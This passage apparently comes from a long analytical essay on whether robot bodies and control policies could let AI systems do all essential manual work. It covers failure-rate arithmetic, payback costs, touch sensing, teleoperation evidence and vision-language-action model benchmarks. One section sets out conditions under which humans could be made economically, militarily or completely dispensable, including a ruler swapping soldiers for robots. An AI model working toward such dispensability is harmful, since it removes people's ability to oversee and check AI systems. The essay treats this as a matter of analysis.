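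The list of activities comes from O*NET, but Binder chose the categories and decided what goes in each. Another analyst might move many of the tasks. Binder describes the division between factory, field and repair work as approximate, since factory workers also fix machines and maintenance workers do plenty of routine servicing. He also did not grade the construction tasks individually. He thinks machines could do most of them because the work is coarse and heavy, and a machine can supply the force.

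Schaal's (2025) *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* supports Binder on repair but less clearly on construction. Schaal scored 19,000 O*NET tasks using criteria based on Moravec's paradox, including how much tacit knowledge a task takes and how much data exists for it. Maintenance, agriculture and construction came out as the least exposed to automation. But Schaal and Binder address different questions. Binder assumes that AGI already exists and asks whether anyone could build suitable bodies for it, while Schaal's criteria include gaps in today's algorithms, which Binder assumes have been closed.

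Splitting jobs into tasks can also make them look easier to automate than they are. A technician hears an odd noise, works out where it is coming from, opens a panel and tightens a clamp. Listed as tasks, much of this is perception and judgement, which don't require hands. But even if AI did those tasks, her employer would still need someone there to do the manual work. It could cut staff only if one person could do the manual parts of several jobs, which is difficult when the jobs are far apart.

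Binder guesses that someone with AGI who tried to automate all of this work today would fail at a few percent of the tasks. The hardest would be tasks done by feel, such as fastening a connector behind a flange where no camera can see it, and tasks involving floppy things such as cables. Machines can cut, strip, crimp, splice and tape wires, but none can lay out a whole wiring harness, the bundle of cables that runs through a car or an appliance. A larger share of the work would be possible but awkward, because people designed the equipment for human hands.

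Output could still rise about 33-fold if robots left 3% of the work to people. But even a gap that small could prevent robots from being self-sufficient. Robots contain many cables, so a population of robots that couldn't install wiring couldn't build more robots of the same design.

AI systems might be able to build new facilities that suit robots better. Binder suggests that a new industrial economy could have cables where machines can reach them and parts that slide into place on pins. Robots could pull out a faulty module and repair it on a bench, much as airlines and data centres already do. Lee accepts a version of this, in which cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after someone had fitted the world's machines with bigger knobs. The dexterity robots need therefore depends on how much of the world someone is willing to rebuild for them. A robot that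 could run a power station designed for robots might be useless in one that opened in 1985, and the AI systems may need the old station until the new one is ready.

### What failures cost in people

Robots that can do every task might still need a lot of help if they often make mistakes. The numbers that follow are illustrative, not measured.

Suppose a million robots each attempt an action, such as picking up a part or turning a bolt, every 20 seconds, and a person spends five minutes fixing each failure. At a 99% success rate, each robot makes 180 attempts an hour, fails 1.8 times and needs nine minutes of human help, so the million robots keep 150,000 people busy at any moment.

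| Success rate per attempt | Average time between one robot's failures | People on duty if they help remotely | People on duty if each failure also takes an hour of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33 minutes | 150,000 | 1,950,000 |
| 99.9% | 5.6 hours | 15,000 | 195,000 |
| 99.99% | 56 hours | 1,500 | 19,500 |

A robot that is right 99% of the time needs a hundred times as many helpers as one that is right 99.99% of the time. The figure of 1,500 counts only the helpers on duty at any moment. If the robots work around the clock and each helper works 40 hours a week, keeping 1,500 on duty takes about 6,300 employees. That is roughly the situation Cotra put to Lee, with millions of robots and thousands of humans. Reducing the workforce to several hundred employees would require robots that are right 99.999% of the time.

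This calculation assumes that failures arrive evenly and that a robot keeps up its pace. If robots stop while they get help, they make fewer attempts, and the 150,000 falls to about 130,000. A storm or a bad software update would raise the number, because thousands of robots might need help at once.

A robot that rarely fails at a single action can still often fail at a whole job. If replacing a pump takes 200 separate actions and the robot can't recover from a mistake, it will finish the job without help 13% of the time at 99% success per action, 82% of the time at 99.9%, and 98% of the time at 99.99%.

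Robots need much less human help if they can recover from their own mistakes. Binder argues that a factory process that runs correctly 99.9% of the time is good enough if the AI recognises the exceptions and directs the robot arms to deal with them. In the illustration, a robot that succeeded 99% of the time but fixed nine out of ten of its own mistakes would need no more human help than one that succeeded 99.9% of the time. The most important measure is therefore how often a person has to step in. Mistakes that the robot doesn't notice are a separate problem, because the damage may come later, as when a badly tightened bolt holds for a week and then causes a flood.

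Travel takes up a lot of people's time because even a small failure requires a trip. With half an hour's journey each way, a five-minute fix takes 65 minutes, and at 99% success each robot would need almost two people. Equipment that can't wait, like the jammed rock crusher, needs someone on site already. A million robots spread over 20,000 such sites would need at least 20,000 people on duty, even at 99.99% success. Making the robots more reliable wouldn't reduce that number until the sites could safely wait for a visitor or do without one.

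Robots also wear out. Lee's example is a humanoid that has to go back to the factory after a week because a motor in its elbow has ground down. If every robot in the illustration needed two hours of human repair work a week, repairs would occupy about 12,000 people at any moment, eight times as many as failed actions would at a 99.99% success rate. Other robots could do the repairs, but only if they were already good at the kind of work Binder thinks is hardest to automate.

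### When a robot pays for itself

A robot has to be worth the money before companies will buy it, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Binder supposes that a robot costs $30,000 and replaces a worker who costs $30 an hour. The robot would earn back its price in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks if it works day and night. That price is plausible with mass production. Binder points out that a humanoid uses much the same kinds of parts as a car, and the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized one for about $13,500.

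The other assumptions are more generous. They are that the robot works as fast as a person, never stops to recharge or wait for a repair, and has useful work to do day and night, and that the employer pays nothing for installation, electricity, computing or human help. Today's humanoids fall far short of this. According to Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up*, most of them can't do much useful work, and people mainly buy them for research or marketing.

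Suppose another illustrative robot, less capable than the last, works half as fast as a person for 12 hours a day, so it saves $15 of labour an hour. It succeeds at 99% of its attempts and needs nine minutes of help an hour, as in the earlier example, which costs $4.50. Power, computing and repairs cost another $3. That leaves $7.50 an hour, and the robot pays for itself in about 11 months. Many companies would still buy it if it lasted much longer than that. But if its success rate fell to 97%, the help would cost $13.50 an hour and the robot would never pay for itself.

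Whether robots replace people depends as much on wages as on what the robots can do. If displaced workers competed for the same job and pushed its cost down to $10 an hour, the 99% robot would save only 50 cents an hour after expenses and take nearly 14 years to pay for itself. People would keep the job, but at a third of the previous pay.

An economy that runs without people pays no wages, so what matters is how much work and material goes into each robot. Binder finds that even if robots and chips took ten times as much work and material to make, his automated economy would grow at nearly the same rate, because they make up only a small part of what it produces.

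### Different requirements for different losses

Office workers could lose their pay without any robots. Forethought expects AI-directed human labour to raise physical output tenfold, with people still doing the manual work. Economic marginalisation requires robots only when employers want to replace manual workers too, and employers can then start with the easiest jobs.

A ruler who fears that soldiers will disobey might pay far more for a military robot than a soldier costs, and accept that many will break. Guarding a building or dropping a bomb takes less dexterity than replacing a cooling pump, but opponents deliberately create situations that the robots haven't encountered before. The force would also need mechanics, and their refusal to work would still be a problem for the ruler unless they could be replaced too.

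Even slow, clumsy and expensive robots could make humans completely dispensable, as long as no essential job still required a person.

| | Economic marginalisation | Political and military marginalisation | Complete dispensability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dexterity | None for office work; enough for common tasks in manual jobs | Enough to move, watch and use weapons | Enough for every essential repair, perhaps on equipment designed for robots |
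| Generality | One job at a time | Unfamiliar places and hostile crowds or armies | The whole chain from mines to chips |
| Reliability | Help costs less than the labour saved | Too few helpers to stop the force by refusing | No essential failure that only a person can fix |
| Durability | Longer than the payback time | Long enough to outlast a revolt or a war | Long enough to build and equip a successor |
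| Learning | Helpful, though engineers can retrain the robot | Fast enough to keep up with opponents | Good enough to solve faults that nobody foresaw |
| Cost | Less than a worker for the same output | Whatever the ruler will pay for obedience | Less work to build and maintain than the robot provides |

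## Are robots held back by their bodies or by their control?

A robot may drop a gasket because its fingers can't feel it slipping, or because its policy has no good response to the slip. In Cotra and Lee, Cotra leans towards thinking that humanoids aren't very useful yet because of bad brains rather than bad bodies. Lee thinks the bodies are a long way from good enough.

The answer could move the arrival of capable robots by years. A company can copy better control software to every robot it has already sold, but to give robots better hands it has to test the new design until it breaks, set up production and build a pair for each robot. So if control is the weak part, an AI that became as good as people at remote work might make existing robots far more useful within months. If bodies are the weak part, the same AI would be controlling machines that can't sense what they are holding and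 have to stop after ten minutes.

Bodies and control also affect each other. Humanoids walk much better than they did ten years ago, partly because of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). But Sangbae Kim of MIT told Quanta Magazine that people had tried this long before, and that robots with conventional motors broke when the control software made a mistake. The method became practical on real machines once springier electric motors, which Kim pioneered, could absorb impacts.

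### Hands and touch

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argues in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* that people rely on touch far more than humanoid companies assume. A human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Different types respond to pressure, skin stretching, and the faint vibration of an object starting to slip. Sensors in the muscles and tendons also let people feel how hard they are pushing.

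Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, researchers have anaesthetised her fingertips, though she can still feel the rest of her hand. She fails several times to pick up a match, fumbles as she turns it round, and takes about four times as long.

Robot hands have far fewer touch sensors than human hands. Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* quotes an article from the newsletter Construction Physics that mentions one hand with 17 and another, from Unitree, with 94. Robot hands are also weaker. An average man can lift at least 20 kg with each hand, while NASA's Robonaut 2 hand could carry 9 kg and the Shadow Dexterous Hand, which closely copies the human one, 4 kg. Good copies are also expensive. *Foundations of Touch*, a survey of touch sensing, puts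 the price of the Shadow hand at over $100,000, although researchers can 3D-print a simpler hand called LEAP for about $2,000.

Adding thousands of sensors is technically difficult. The roboticist Matei Ciocarlie told Smithsonian Magazine some years ago that nobody really knew how to build sensors as dense as those in a fingertip, and that getting the wires out would be very hard even if they did. Most industrial robots avoid the problem by using suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s, instead of jointed fingers. According to Brooks, nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industrial use.

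Brooks also argues that robots have no large store of touch data to learn from. Machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text because people already had good ways of recording them. Speech recognition, for example, starts from methods that telephone engineers developed to preserve whatever a listener needs to hear. Nobody has an equivalent for touch. When Brooks wrote in September 2025, Tesla and Figure were training their humanoids on videos of people doing tasks. A video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, and a foam cup needs about a tenth of the grip that a similar-looking ceramic mug does.

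Recording a teleoperated robot doesn't fully solve this. In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson pointed out that the operators can't feel what the robot's hands touch either. He guessed from videos that their movements were accurate to within one to three centimetres, which is precise enough for folding towels but not for fastening a small connector.

This part of Brooks's case is as much about control as about bodies. Even with a perfect hand, today's robots would still have to learn how to use it. But a robot with reasonable sensors could collect its own touch data by handling things, and then the lack of recorded human touch data wouldn't matter much.

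### How far cameras can go

Holson set his household challenges partly to find tasks that robots with cameras and simple grippers couldn't do. He expected that inserting a key or spreading peanut butter would need force sensors. Physical Intelligence's robots did both without them, and Holson said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible. A wrist camera can show the robot's rubber fingertips bending or the knife sinking into the bread, and the control policy can infer the force from the images.

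So touch isn't necessary for every task that people do by touch. But the robots took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all of these tasks, according to an article on humanoids by Understanding AI (2026), and they failed nearly half the time. The woman with numb fingertips also took four times as long. The two tests weren't designed to be compared, but if Brooks is right, we would expect robots to be slow. Pulkit Agrawal of MIT told Quanta Magazine that going slowly avoids the need to control force. He compared it to pushing a chair with a car, which a driver can do accurately at a crawl. Poor control policies could also make robots slow, so their pace doesn't show whether their bodies or their control is holding them back.

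Touch sensing is getting better too. Engineers at the University of Texas at Austin built robot fingers that detect slipping through changes in air pressure. Axios' *UT researchers develop sensitive robot hands* (2026) reports that they tested the fingers on 31 objects, including raspberries, crisps and billiard balls. UT Austin's *Robot Hands So Sensitive They Can Grab a Potato Chip* says the fingers succeeded in 91.9% of single attempts to grasp an object and detected 93% of slips with no false alarms. Grasping a raspberry is much simpler than striking a match, but the result suggests that robots can get some of the most useful information from touch without 17,000 sensors.

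### Heat, wear and falls

Lee cares at least as much about how long a robot can work. His example is a prototype that costs perhaps a million dollars, runs for an hour or two on its battery and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for 10 to 30 years in all sorts of places if it gets food and rest.

Robots on sale are much cheaper than that prototype, but they still need frequent breaks. The analyst Reyk Knuhtsen told a podcast that a year or two ago, Unitree's small $13,500 humanoid, the G1, could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for at most five minutes before it overheated and had to rest for half an hour or more. Unitree has improved it, and Knuhtsen says operators now get five to 15 minutes of work for every 10 minutes of rest, so it works between 33% and 60% of the time, not counting charging time. The G1 is a cheap machine, and robots with better motors may not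 have the same overheating problem.

Figure's humanoid robot ran for more than 1,250 hours at BMW, about 3% of the roughly 36,000 hours a person works in 20 years of manual labour. In *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, Figure reports few hardware failures and says the forearm failed most often. The forearm had to fit three directions of movement into a tight space that also got hot. Robots don't have to last as long as a human career if replacements are cheap, but Figure's experience suggests that limited space makes it hard to build a forearm that is both dexterous and durable.

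Walking robots can also fall on people. Brooks advises staying at least three metres from a full-size one when it is moving. Small humanoids seem safe to stand beside, but a robot twice as tall with the same proportions has eight times the mass and falls from twice the height, so it hits the ground with about 16 times the energy. Most legged humanoids also collapse if their motors stop. Agility Robotics keeps its working humanoids in enclosures away from people. The company 1X has made its home robot NEO light and yielding, but still excludes families with young children from this year's tests.

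Falls are a serious obstacle to selling robots for homes and shared workplaces. They matter much less for self-sufficient AI, because a robot that falls over in a factory without people can only damage equipment, and many of the AI's robots could have wheels anyway. Brooks expects plenty of useful robots within 15 years, with wheels, varying numbers of arms and mostly simple grippers, though he thinks people will still call them humanoids. He has a commercial interest in this prediction, because his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to explain to investors why they don't have legs.

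### Putting a better brain in the same body

Binder defines AGI as an AI that can do essentially all remote work. He expects it to be able to operate robots because remote work already includes driving cranes, flying drones and performing surgery from a distance. Even if remote work were defined to exclude those jobs, Binder thinks the rest would require spatial reasoning, real-time control and the ability to keep learning, and that these are most of what it takes to operate a robot. People learn to operate an unfamiliar machine passably within hours and proficiently within months.

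If he is right, the AI could start work without first doing years of robotics research. A reader of Inference Magazine made the same point about a sudden, very large advance in AI. The reader argued that robotics would then be no harder than teleoperated robotics, because any AI that advanced could learn to steer a robot as well as a person can.

The weakest step is getting from knowing what to do to doing it fast enough. Large AI models are too slow to choose every finger movement. *In good hands*, an article that argues for better robot hands, gives examples where a robot must respond within milliseconds, such as steadying a package that has started to slip. Binder would have a large model make the decisions and a small, fast policy carry them out, as several companies already do. He thinks the small policy is a good candidate for brute-force training, since a grasp lasts only a second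 or two and a simulator can run it a huge number of times. That depends on simulators getting better at modelling contact, which they still do poorly for many tasks. The robot would also still need decent sensors, so that the fast policy has something to react to.

### What human operators have managed

The best evidence for Binder's view comes from robots controlled by people. Technicians have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the 1940s, and surgeons now routinely operate through robotic instruments. In a Wall Street Journal test that Binder describes, an operator in a virtual-reality headset used NEO to load a dishwasher, fetch a bottle from the fridge and fold laundry. Russ Tedrake, another MIT roboticist, told Quanta Magazine that existing hardware is "incredibly capable" when a person teleoperates it, and that people who blame the hardware are making excuses.

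Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in 2024. Understanding AI concludes that human operators were apparently controlling them, because the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software wasn't. The robots had the same bodies whether people or software controlled them, so the difference had to come from control.

If a teleoperated robot succeeds at a task, its body must be capable of that task. The body may also be capable of tasks the robot fails at, because the operator may have had a poor view, felt nothing, or been unable to control each finger separately. A better connection between operator and robot could therefore reveal abilities the body already had. The Robot Report describes one attempt to build such a connection, the Tactile Telerobot, which combines Shadow hands and fingertip sensors with gloves that let the operator feel what the robot touches. An AI could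 go further by reading every sensor directly and pooling what it learned from thousands of robots.

What a robot can do under teleoperation is a lower bound on the dexterity its body allows. It isn't a lower bound on durability, because a robot that folds one shirt for a reporter may not be able to fold shirts all year. It also doesn't mean that a good operator can always make up for a bad hand. In *Advanced Dexterous Manipulation for IED Defeat*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, Anderson (2011) said that disarming homemade bombs can require intricate work that the grippers on bomb-squad robots can't do. Skilled humans controlled those robots, and Sandia was looking into giving the robots better hands.

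People who lack normal hands also show what a good brain can do with a poor body. Some people with amputated arms use a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers that they open by pulling a cable with their shoulders. It gives them almost no sense of touch, yet Binder notes that some of them farm, weld and work in construction. People with numb fingertips can pick up a full glass without spilling it, and those whose numbness is permanent learn to guide their hands by sight.

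A reader of Brooks's essay raised the case of Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks replied that her dexterity was well below what factory work or nursing requires. He added that many people without arms live great lives but couldn't do factory jobs unless somebody reorganised the work. Humanoid companies promise robots that can replace workers without such changes.

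Brooks and Binder disagree less than they seem to. Brooks is attacking the claim that humanoids will soon do everything people do, at the same speed and in the same workplaces. Binder's argument only requires machines that can do the essential work in some way, in factories that AI systems may have designed for them. A welder with a split hook is therefore good evidence for Binder's claim but does little to refute Brooks's. The example is imperfect even for Binder, because the welder can still feel the pull of the cable and has a human shoulder and elbow.

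### Where are the remote manual workers?

If robot bodies were good enough, employers could already hire people in poor countries to operate them over the internet. Plenty of people would do it for a dollar or two an hour, and they have the general intelligence that AI lacks. Yet teleoperated robots are rare outside dangerous places, operating theatres and the collection of training data. This is probably the best argument that bodies are holding robots back.

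The work can still be expensive even when the operators are cheap. If a robot costs $40,000 to buy and install and lasts for 4,000 hours of work, it costs $10 an hour. With an operator who earns $1 an hour and works at a quarter of the speed of someone on the spot, the employer would pay $44 for work that a local person could do in an hour. The example includes installation because, as Understanding AI reports, a robot's sticker price has historically been well under half the cost of deploying it.

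| | Cost of one human hour's worth of work |
|---|---|
| Remote operator at quarter speed, robot lasts 4,000 hours | $44 |
| AI with negligible running costs at full speed, same robot | $10 |
| Remote operator at quarter speed, robot lasts 20,000 hours | $12 |
| AI at full speed, robot lasts 20,000 hours | $2 |

In this example, better control would save about as much as a longer-lasting body. The employer would reject the remote operator in the first row even though the robot could physically do the job, so the rarity of teleoperation doesn't show that bodies lack dexterity. It also doesn't show that control is the only problem.

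Employers have other reasons to hold back. Signals from an operator overseas take time to reach the robot, which makes it harder to catch things that slip. An AI could avoid this delay by running near the robot. Manufacturers have also had little reason to make strong, general-purpose bodies that nothing could control well. Binder thinks this is why nobody sells a general construction robot, although suitable arms and vehicles exist. In his view, the shortage of good bodies is partly a result of bad control, and manufacturers would start to fix it once an AI could control such bodies well.

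That last reply is plausible but hard to test, because it could explain the absence of robots from almost any job. If existing bodies were close to matching human ones, wages differ enough between countries that somebody should have found a few ordinary jobs where teleoperation is profitable. The shortage of such jobs is fairly strong evidence against the idea that today's humanoids need only better software.

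### Where both sides expect trouble

Brooks shares Binder's doubts about work done by feel, and gives the example of reaching into the inside pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by touch and pulling out the right one. A wrist camera is little help once the hand is inside, and the grippers on today's robots have almost no sense of touch. DSIAC, a US defence information centre, describes a dexterous research hand that can work in the dark, but finding a hidden fastener in an old machine is much harder than working in the dark in a laboratory.

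Floppy materials such as cables are hard for robots to handle for two reasons. The robot has to predict how the cable will move, and better AI should help with that. It may also need better fingers to tighten or loosen its grip as the cable shifts, which people do by reflex when they feel it move.

Heavy force is difficult for a different reason. Industrial arms can lift as much as 2,300 kg, but they are huge and bolted to the floor. The household demonstrations Binder looked at included no digging or power tools. A person braced against something solid can push about three times as hard as someone standing free. A robot could similarly brace itself by clamping onto a pipe or a heavy cart, though a cramped space may have nothing suitable.

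Replacing the failed cooling pump combines all of these, because it involves hidden bolts, a hard push on the rusted bolt and a power cable. An AI with human-level judgement might use existing hardware to replace most of the other pumps in the building but still have to call the technician for this one.

### How much AI could speed up better bodies

If robot bodies were inadequate, an AI could try to design better ones. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency is already funding touch-sensitive skins and artificial muscles, and Inference Magazine uses these projects to examine how much of the research depends on intelligence. Electric motors are heavy for the force they produce, and they work badly when engineers shrink them to fit a finger. AI could suggest new materials and better places to put the sensors. But researchers would still have to make samples and test them in use, because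 a simulation can't fully predict how an artificial skin will hold up after a month of hard work.

Most of the roboticists who spoke to Quanta Magazine wanted better touch sensors and lighter, more yielding hands, and none thought artificial muscles would be necessary. Companies that sell hardware tend to be more pessimistic about the hardware. Shadow Robot, which makes the Shadow hand, says that dexterity limits robots more than intelligence does and that rugged industrial humanoids are at least a decade away. Agility Robotics, in *Physical AI Is Enabled By Mechanical Hardware*, rejects the idea that robot bodies will become a commodity. Both companies may be right, but they would also like customers to think that hands and bodies are hard to make. Tedrake's research is on control, so his confidence in the hardware isn't entirely neutral either.

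Binder expects designs to improve while factories are building robots in large numbers, so poor early models wouldn't cause much delay. This is probably right for faults that show up quickly, such as a gripper that keeps dropping screws, because AI operators could report exactly what went wrong and engineers could change the next batch.

Some faults appear only after long use. A few of Agility's robots had been working for some time when they began to collapse whenever they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing slightly with every step, and after thousands of steps it had bent enough that crouching unplugged a cable. A clever AI might have found the cause sooner, but the robots still had to walk those steps before the fault appeared. Testing whether a robot hand lasts 20,000 hours takes more than two years, even if the hand runs nonstop. Engineers can save time by testing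 many hands at once and treating them more roughly, but then they have to guess how well rough treatment reproduces years of ordinary wear.

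## How well do robots cope with unfamiliar places, objects and tasks?

Even a robot with good hands will fail at an unfamiliar pump if its policy can't generalise from the fifty pumps it has practised on. Developers mostly hope to solve this problem with vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and an instruction and output movements. How these models work explains much of where they succeed and fail.

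### From a camera image to a movement

Training starts from a vision-language model, a neural network already trained on web images and text to describe pictures and answer questions about them. Physical Intelligence's robot model π0.7, for example, builds on Gemma 3, a small open model from Google. A network like this may be able to identify a wrench and describe its use, but it has not yet been trained to move one.

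Operators then steer robots through tasks by teleoperation while a computer records the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the operator's commands. Each recording gets a label, such as "pick up the plate". The model learns mostly by imitation, as training adjusts the network to make the operator's actual commands as probable as possible, given the images and the label.

A large model is too slow to control an arm directly, so developers attach a smaller network, called the action expert, that produces many commands at once. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that outputs 50 commands at a time, each giving target positions for the arms and grippers. Most of the robots in the paper carry out 50 commands a second, so each batch covers one second of their movement.

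If half the operators reached around a cup on the left and half on the right, an action expert that learned the average of their movements would knock the cup over. Many developers avoid this with flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a single movement in a few small steps.

During training, the computer takes a real batch of commands A and a batch of random noise ε, and mixes them in the proportion s:

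A_s = sA + (1 − s)ε

The mixture is pure noise when s is 0 and the operator's movement when s is 1. The network receives the mixture, s, the camera images and the instruction, and learns to predict A − ε, the direction from the noise to the movement.

Suppose the operator moved the gripper 4 cm to the right and the random starting value is 6 cm to the left, or −6. At the halfway point, −1, the correct prediction is 4 − (−6) = 10. When the robot works alone, with no operator's movement to aim for, it starts at −6, the network predicts something close to 10, and the computer moves a fifth of that distance five times, ending near 4. From another random start, the gripper might go around the other side of the cup, but it should rarely end up in the middle.

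The robots in Ai and colleagues' tests carry out only the first 15 or 25 commands in each batch of 50, then switch to a new one based on fresh images. At 50 commands a second, they switch two or three times a second. A slower process divides a request such as "clean the kitchen" into steps such as "open the fridge door". Those words don't specify how to grip the handle, so π0.7 can also use an image generator to draw what the cameras should see a few seconds later.

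All of this helps the robot do what an operator would have done in a similar situation. Recognising which situations are similar is the difficult part, and a robot can get that wrong when the room, object or task is unfamiliar.

### Unfamiliar rooms

Robots have made the most progress with unfamiliar rooms. *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier Physical Intelligence model in three real homes that were absent from its training data. Wheeled robots with two arms had to put dishes in a sink, clothes in a laundry basket and loose items in a drawer. Each task usually took two to five minutes. Scores were averaged over ten attempts at each task and included partial credit, so putting away half the dishes scored about 50%. The paper reports that the robots succeeded consistently, but even a robot that succeeded in all ten attempts might fail a fifth of the time in the long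 run.

A second experiment shows what made the unfamiliar rooms manageable. The researchers trained versions of the model on recordings from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations, keeping the number of distinct training samples the same so that only the variety changed. In mock homes that the model hadn't seen, scores generally rose with the number of training locations. The version with 104 locations did about as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes themselves, so being in an unfamiliar home made little difference for these chores.

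The hundred homes weren't enough without other data. Only about 400 hours of recordings came from wheeled robots doing household tasks, and 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including fixed arms, laboratory robots and captioned web images. Versions trained without those sources did much worse, even when their training included the test homes.

π0.7 has since had to follow more varied instructions. Ai and colleagues set it 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were new to it, each with three to six instructions about tidying, using furniture or wiping up spills. It followed far more of the instructions correctly than the company's two previous models.

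These results are encouraging for the case of the failed pump in its narrow corridor, since a developer could probably collect recordings from a hundred plant rooms. But the company that built the models also ran both sets of tests, and the chores required little precision. A robot can put a plate almost anywhere in a sink, but it has to fit a gasket in exactly one place. When Physical Intelligence released π0.5, it acknowledged that the model was meant to handle new settings, not to learn new skills or be especially dexterous.

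### Unfamiliar objects, and familiar ones in new combinations

Black and colleagues also asked robots to pick particular objects off a kitchen counter, including kinds of object missing from the robot data. Success improved as the training data covered more locations, but more slowly for the new kinds of object than for new examples of familiar ones. Removing the web images from training made little difference to the ordinary chores but hurt performance on new kinds of object, probably because those images may include thousands of pictures of, say, whisks, even if the robot has never picked one up.

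A robot may recognise something and still not go to it. *Correcting Where, Preserving How* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) started with ten simulated tasks that robot models do well, then changed one thing at a time: where the object should go, which object to move, what kind of object it was, or the surrounding scene. Except in the test with new objects, the robots had seen all the elements before, but not in that combination. They made 200 attempts for each kind of change.

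| Model | Original tasks | After one change | Familiar tasks in a different scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 39.0% | 41.0% |
| X-VLA | 97.6% | 20.6% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.6% | 14.0% | 6.5% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 94.6% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| π0 | 86.0% | 8.5% | 0.5% |

The robots had partly memorised the scenes, so their scores of 94% to 98% on the original tasks overstated their skill. If every recording with a certain background shows the arm moving to the bowl, the model can make the right movement in training without using the word "bowl", and it will still move to the bowl when someone asks for the plate. π0.5 did better with an unfamiliar object (49.5%) than when told to move a different familiar object (25.0%), perhaps because it had no learned movement to override.

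Zhang and colleagues separate each stage of a task into two parts:

P(success) = P(reaching the right thing) × P(success once there)

The researchers found that the robots often failed because they didn't reach the right object, though they could usually do the task once they had. For example, a hypothetical robot that succeeds 90% of the time after reaching the right object, but only 39% of the time overall, must be reaching it in about 43% of attempts. They added a program that moves the gripper to the correct object and then returns control to the unchanged robot model. This raised success by up to 57 percentage points in simulation and up to 75 on a real robot arm.

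This result is more hopeful than the table suggests, because pointing a robot at the right object is much easier than teaching it to use its hands. But the fix depends on separate software to locate the objects, which is a reasonable requirement for a bowl on a table but less so for two bolts behind a pipe.

Newer models may also be less prone to this failure. Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 by asking it to put rubbish in the dish bin and dishes in the rubbish, the opposite of what all its recordings showed. It did much better than the previous models. It had only seen food moved from the fridge to the microwave, and it needed the generated pictures of what to do next to move food the other way. Zhang and colleagues didn't test π0.7, so nobody yet knows how much of the drop from 94% to 39% it would avoid.

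### Unfamiliar tasks

New tasks are the hardest kind of change for a robot, because they may require movements that nobody has demonstrated. When Epoch AI reviewed robot abilities in February 2026, developers had rarely shown robots generalising to new tasks. Ai and colleagues report that π0.7, released two months later, could do several short tasks for which they had collected no robot data, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker and wiping headphones with a cloth.

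The robot couldn't complete longer tasks from a single request. The best-known example is cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the robot made a few false starts and completed only part of the job when an operator just told it to load the sweet potato. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) gives success rates of 5% without guidance and 95% with it.

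So the robot could already make the necessary movements but couldn't work out their order. After several coaching sessions, the developers used the coach's instructions to train the part of the system that chooses the next step. The robot could then do the task alone about as well as it had with a live coach, and nobody had to teleoperate it. This bears on whether humans would still be needed, because the robot had lacked instructions, and language models are good at writing those. An AI watching through the robot's cameras could plausibly do the coaching. But coaching only works for steps the robot can already do, so it wouldn't help with a rusted bolt if the robot had never pushed hard on a wrench.

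It is also hard to tell how new the task was. Physical Intelligence searched its training data and found two recordings of robots closing air fryers, and some related recordings in a public dataset. The movements in these recordings looked quite different from what the robot did in the test. Ai and colleagues say they can't be sure which tasks count as unseen in a collection that large, and argue that the distinction has little practical importance if the user only has to ask for the task. That is true when the request resembles something in the collection, but the distinction still matters for predicting how the robot would handle a fault unlike anything in it.

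With those qualifications, Ai and colleagues say that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. A drop in the success rate from 90% to 70% triples the failures, and so roughly triples the number of people needed to step in when robots fail.

To test π0.7 on a new robot body, researchers had it fold shirts with two large industrial arms, although all the recordings of folding came from small, light arms. It succeeded 80% of the time. Ten expert operators who had folded shirts with other robots succeeded 80.6% of the time when they steered the industrial arms for the first time. The model also changed its technique, gripping the cloth from directly above, whereas the operators of the small arms had come in at an angle. If this holds for other tasks, developers can train expensive robots on recordings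 from cheap ones.

In August 2026 Generalist AI, another American robotics company, released GEN-1.5, which can attempt a task after a single demonstration. According to tbreak, the demonstration lasts 3 to 12 seconds and can come from the robot itself or from a person using handheld grippers. The model keeps the demonstration in its memory and imitates it without further training, much as a chatbot can follow an example in a user's message. *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园, describes a test in which researchers taught a robot to sweep blocks into a bowl with a brush, then replaced the brush with a banana. The robot laid the banana sideways against the table and swept with it.

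GEN-1.5 is some way from letting a robot watch a mechanic free one bolt and then free the next itself, which would be very useful. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes the tasks as simple and short, and IoT Tech News (2026) calls the success rates modest.

The products companies sell also suggest that these models still need extra training for new jobs. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence began offering outside developers its latest models through an online service. According to the company's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), customers upload recordings of their own robots and fine-tune a model on them, which means training it further for their particular job. The company says its models greatly reduce the data and effort this takes, but most customers wouldn't need to upload anything if the models could reliably do a new job on request.

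### Tests that nobody chose to suit one robot

Developers choose which tasks to show, and that choice can affect the results more than the robot does. In April 2026 Generalist AI announced GEN-1. The company says it succeeds more than 99% of the time on several simple tasks after about an hour of robot data for each. Earlier models averaged 64% on the same tasks, according to The Robot Report.

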